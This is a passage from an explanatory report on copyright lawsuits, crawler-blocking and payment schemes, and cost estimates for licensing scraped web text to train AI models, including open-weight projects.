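LAION, a German nonprofit, used Common Crawl to build a free list of billions of captioned images. A photographer sued in Hamburg because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures while checking it. In 2024 the court ruled for LAION under the research exception, even though companies could also use the list, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025.

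Courts also disagree about whether a model's weights are a copy of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies that the text-mining rule did not cover. The same month London's High Court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures. Under the Munich view, anyone who publishes a model's weights would also be distributing whatever the model had memorised, so open-weight developers face more risk than companies that keep their weights private.

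### Passing on scraped text

Selling scraped pages raises a different question from training on them. On 2 November 2026 The New York Times sued Brave Software, and the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News sued it separately the same day. Brave sells access to a search index of more than 30 billion pages, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*. Both complaints name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers. The publishers allege that they can't block Brave's crawler because Brave has never disclosed its name. They also argue that the sales threaten their income from subscriptions, advertising and licences, according to Katz (2026), in *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*.

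News Corp had already made similar claims in July, alleging that Brave sells extracts of up to about 250 words, roughly five times the length of an ordinary search snippet (News Corp (2026)). Brave had gone to court first, in March 2025, after News Corp demanded payment. It asked a judge in San Francisco to declare its indexing lawful, arguing that copying pages into an index is something "all search engine operators must do to exist" (Claims Journal (2025)).

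The three regional papers accuse Brave of direct infringement, for its own copying, and of two kinds of indirect infringement. Contributory infringement broadly means knowingly helping others infringe, and vicarious infringement means profiting from infringement that one could have stopped. Both depend on the customers having infringed, so if training is fair use, Brave can't be liable for helping anyone train, though the claim about its own copying would survive.

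Common Crawl should have some legal advantages over Brave. Its crawler identifies itself, it charges nothing, and it can't see what people do with the files, so a claim that it profits from infringement it could have stopped would be weak. But it hands out whole pages, where Brave allegedly sells extracts, and since the publishers' letters of 2026 it can hardly claim not to know of their objections. A broad ruling that distributing scraped copies is unlawful would threaten both Common Crawl and AI2, which publishes Olmo's training text so that others can check it. A company that crawls for itself and keeps the data private would be safer, so the law could penalise the developers who are most open about their data.

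Buyers of scraped data may also be liable. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that a judge let a case against Perplexity go ahead, finding it plausible that the company conspired to bypass access controls and get Reddit's posts through third-party scrapers. American law forbids bypassing technical protections even if the later use is fair. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* compare robots.txt to a "keep off grass sign" with no legal force, while a server that refuses requests is closer to a technical protection.

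New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act would let news sites harmed by disguised crawlers subpoena service providers to find out who runs them, and sue for damages. By late June 2026 it needed only the governor's signature, according to *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026). A British bill with similar aims is unlikely to pass without government support. A ban on disguise would not affect CCBot and would still help with the kind of traffic that burdens kernel.org, but the New York act covers only news sites, so it would not help libraries, code archives or the gardener.

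### What payment and signalling schemes enforce

Some schemes can stop a crawler, some bind only those who sign a contract, and some merely record what an owner wants.

| Scheme | What it enforces | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing deals | Whatever the two companies' contract states | Dozens signed, mostly with large publishers |
| Wikimedia Enterprise | Terms of a paid data service; the text itself stays free | In use by several large AI companies |
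| Cloudflare Pay Per Crawl | No page for an identified crawler that won't pay | Private beta since July 2025 |
| Cloudflare Pay Per Use | Payment when a page appears in an AI answer | Experiment announced July 2026 |
| Cloudflare's default for new domains | Refusal of training and agent crawlers on pages with advertising | Set for domains joining from 15 September 2026 |
| IETF AI Preferences | Nothing; it standardises how owners state their wishes | Drafts |
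| IETF Web Bot Auth | Proof of which operator sent a request | Adopted by its working group in September 2026 |

#### Contracts

News Corp's deal with Meta is worth up to $50 million a year, according to Tobitt. OpenAI's deals with India's two largest newspaper groups may be worth around $5 million and $3 million a year. Publishers sue some companies while selling to others. CNN has signed with Google and is suing Perplexity, and Brazil's Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement. wikiHow, whose how-to articles are much more like the gardener's guide than newspaper articles are, is also suing OpenAI. It is large enough to pay lawyers, but the gardener would have to wait for someone else's case to be decided.

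The Wikimedia Foundation charges heavy users for a faster and better-organised feed of Wikipedia, whose text anyone may reuse under an open licence. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 the Foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers. A university can still download everything for free, and large companies have a reason to pay without any ruling on copyright. This works because Wikipedia is large, changes constantly and is in everyone's training data, a combination few sites have.

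#### Cloudflare's tolls and blocks

Under Pay Per Crawl, a site chooses whether to allow, block or charge each AI crawler that Cloudflare can identify. A crawler that has to pay receives error code 402 with the price. If its operator accepts, Cloudflare delivers the page and handles the payment. A scraper that passes for a household's browser isn't charged, so the system may collect only from operators that identify their crawlers honestly.

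In July 2026 Cloudflare announced a move towards Pay Per Use, under which publishers earn money when their content appears in an answer. Chowdhury reports that Cloudflare considers the number of fetches a poor guide to a page's value, and that it is testing Pay Per Use with Ceramic.ai and You.com. This is a sensible way to charge search products and assistants for content. It can't easily pay publishers for training, because nobody can tell which training pages contributed to an answer. It also can't cover open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because no company sees the answers.

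Cloudflare's new default is more forceful than its tolls. For domains that join from 15 September 2026, it blocks training and agent crawlers from pages that carry advertising, unless the owner changes the setting. A crawler with several purposes is treated according to whichever purpose the site restricts most, which pushes companies to run separate crawlers for search and training. If the gardener moved the rose site to Cloudflare in October, the default would close the guide to training crawlers only if its page carried an advertisement. The rule is aimed at sites with income to lose, but it is another case of delegated consent.

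#### Standards

The AI Preferences group's charter excludes enforcement. Web Bot Auth lets a site verify a bot's identity. The bot signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public key on the operator's website. The signature shows who sent the request but doesn't prove what the operator will do with the page. Chowdhury, who proposes a system combining identity, terms and payment, accepts that no protocol can stop a company from training on text it has already received.

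Today the schemes that actually block crawlers run on the servers of companies such as Cloudflare. Chowdhury's proposal would let any site enforce its own terms, adding less than a millisecond of processing per request in his tests. It is still one researcher's prototype, and crawler operators would have to adopt it too.

### What a price per page would add up to

Pay Per Crawl has no published standard price, so any cost estimate has to assume one. Chowdhury's sample file lists a price of $0.002 per request for training crawlers. If every owner accepted that price, a developer paid once for each page, and finding owners and processing payments added no cost, a corpus of one billion pages would cost $2 million.

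At $0.002 a page, one billion pages would cost $2 million. A developer who pays before knowing whether a page is any good would spend more, because it would discard many of the pages it buys. Olmo 3's filters kept about one document in 26. At that rate, a developer would have to buy 26 billion pages to keep one billion, at a cost of $52 million. It could spend less by sampling sites first and not paying again for unchanged pages.

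| Price per page | One billion pages | 26 billion pages, to keep one billion | Income for a site with 80,000 articles, per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0002 | $200,000 | $5.2 million | $16 |
| $0.002 | $2 million | $52 million | $160 |
| $0.01 | $10 million | $260 million | $800 |

The last column uses the size of Techdirt and supports Mike Masnick's view that even a large collection of articles is worth little at prices like these. If the gardener's site has 50 pages, each developer would pay 10 cents. At $0.002 per request, the $50 million a year Meta pays News Corp would cover 25 billion page requests, so Meta must be paying for much more than pages, probably including fresh news and freedom from a lawsuit.

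OpenAI could afford these prices, but an open project would find them very hard to pay. A crawl the size of Common Crawl's latest, 2.2 billion pages, would cost $4.4 million each month if every site charged. Chowdhury's sample file lets archives in for free, but a publisher that regards Common Crawl as a supplier to AI companies would have little reason to copy that line.

A price per request also pays sites for the number of pages they serve rather than how useful those pages are. kernel.org could charge about $4,000 a day for the two million commit pages it serves, nearly all of them duplicates, while the gardener's single useful guide earned a fifth of a cent. Some owners would surely generate pages just to charge for them.

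### Four arrangements compared

The rows below describe simplified arrangements. Real systems mix them, as Europe does by combining opt-outs with a research exception.

| Arrangement | Small site | Large publisher | University open-model project | Frontier company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free crawling | Pays for the traffic and gets nothing | Loses fees for training | Cheapest access to the most text | Same access, with a much larger crawler |
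| Opt-out | Can refuse for free, if it knows how | Can refuse, then negotiate | Loses some good text it can't buy back | Loses the same text but can license some of it |
| Paid licences | Earns cents | Earns millions | Has to rely mostly on openly licensed text | Pays, and faces fewer rivals |
| Publicly funded or exempt shared corpus | Serves fewer crawlers if developers use the corpus | Loses some control, unless the fund pays | Gains the most | Keeps its own crawler and may profit from open models |

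Free crawling is the simplest arrangement for open projects, but it puts the burden on site owners. A legislature could limit that burden without changing copyright law by requiring crawlers to identify themselves and slow down on request. These rules would help the gardener more than a licence worth 10 cents. They would not pay a newspaper for its reporting, and the companies with the biggest crawlers would still gain the most.

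An opt-out costs little to run, and so far it has reduced model quality only slightly, apart from a measurable loss in medicine. Critics object that it puts the work on site owners and doesn't reach copies already in circulation. The shared training opt-out that the four largest AI companies back would reduce that work to one line, and the Apertus team has shown that developers can apply today's refusals to old crawls. Open developers would be in trouble if many more of the best sites refused, since universities can't buy the data they would lose.

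Paid licences are arguably the fairest option for owners whose work costs money to make. Critics usually object that they shut out small developers and pay small sites almost nothing. Supporters propose collective licences, under which one organisation sells permission for many owners, much as societies license music to radio stations. Developers would not have to find millions of owners, and the organisation could charge a university far less than OpenAI. But if it divided the money by the page, most owners would earn less than the cost of sending a payment, so the money would probably go to large publishers.

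A shared corpus would suit universities best. Common Crawl already resembles one, but it runs on donations and has no clear legal right to pass on what it collects. A public body could crawl politely, apply opt-outs once for everyone and publish the result. At Chowdhury's sample price, paying for a billion selected pages would cost $2 million, less than HPLT's €6 million budget for cleaning its data. Publishers would object that the state had made their work available to competitors, and a government could neglect the corpus or interfere with what went into it. Paying owners and keeping the filters public would partly address these problems. A public corpus would not stop OpenAI from running its own crawler, so the gardener's server might get no fewer visits than before.

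### Whether an exemption would leak

Many of these proposals depend on treating open or noncommercial developers more leniently, so legislators would first have to decide who qualifies. California's AB 412, a bill that would make developers list the copyrighted works they train on, exempts universities and government bodies. In a June 2026 Techdirt post, Joe Mullin of EFF objects that this leaves out nonprofits, open-source projects and hobbyists. AI2 is a nonprofit institute, not a university, so it might not qualify even though the exemption seems meant for developers like it.

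It is harder to keep companies from benefiting. Once a university publishes weights trained under an exemption, a company can sell a chatbot based on them without crawling anything or paying anyone. Under European law, a body doesn't count as a research organisation if a company that controls it gets preferential access to its results, but nobody has preferential access to a model that everyone can download. In the LAION ruling, the court likewise did not object to companies also using the list.

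A licence on the weights could forbid commercial use, but most definitions of open source rule out such a condition, and it would also exclude the small firms that open models are supposed to help. A possible middle course is Meta's Llama licence, which requires only companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Even then, a company could use the open model to generate training text for its own model, and outsiders would struggle to prove it from the weights.

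Common Crawl's idea of charging for use instead of collection would require the company that earns the money to pay. This works for a chatbot openly built on Olmo, whose training data anyone can inspect, but much less well for one whose owner keeps its origins secret. Companies would therefore have a reason to avoid the most transparent models.

A levy on large companies' income from AI would remove the need to trace what each site contributed to a model. A company would owe the same amount whether it trained on its own crawl, on Common Crawl or on a university's model, so it would gain nothing by passing data through an exempt developer. Universities could train and publish without paying. The levy would also charge companies that had licensed everything they used, though a legislature could let them deduct those fees. Site owners would lose the power to refuse unless the levy came with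 an opt-out. Small sites would still struggle to claim a share, but a fund could spend part of the money on hosting and bot protection for them.
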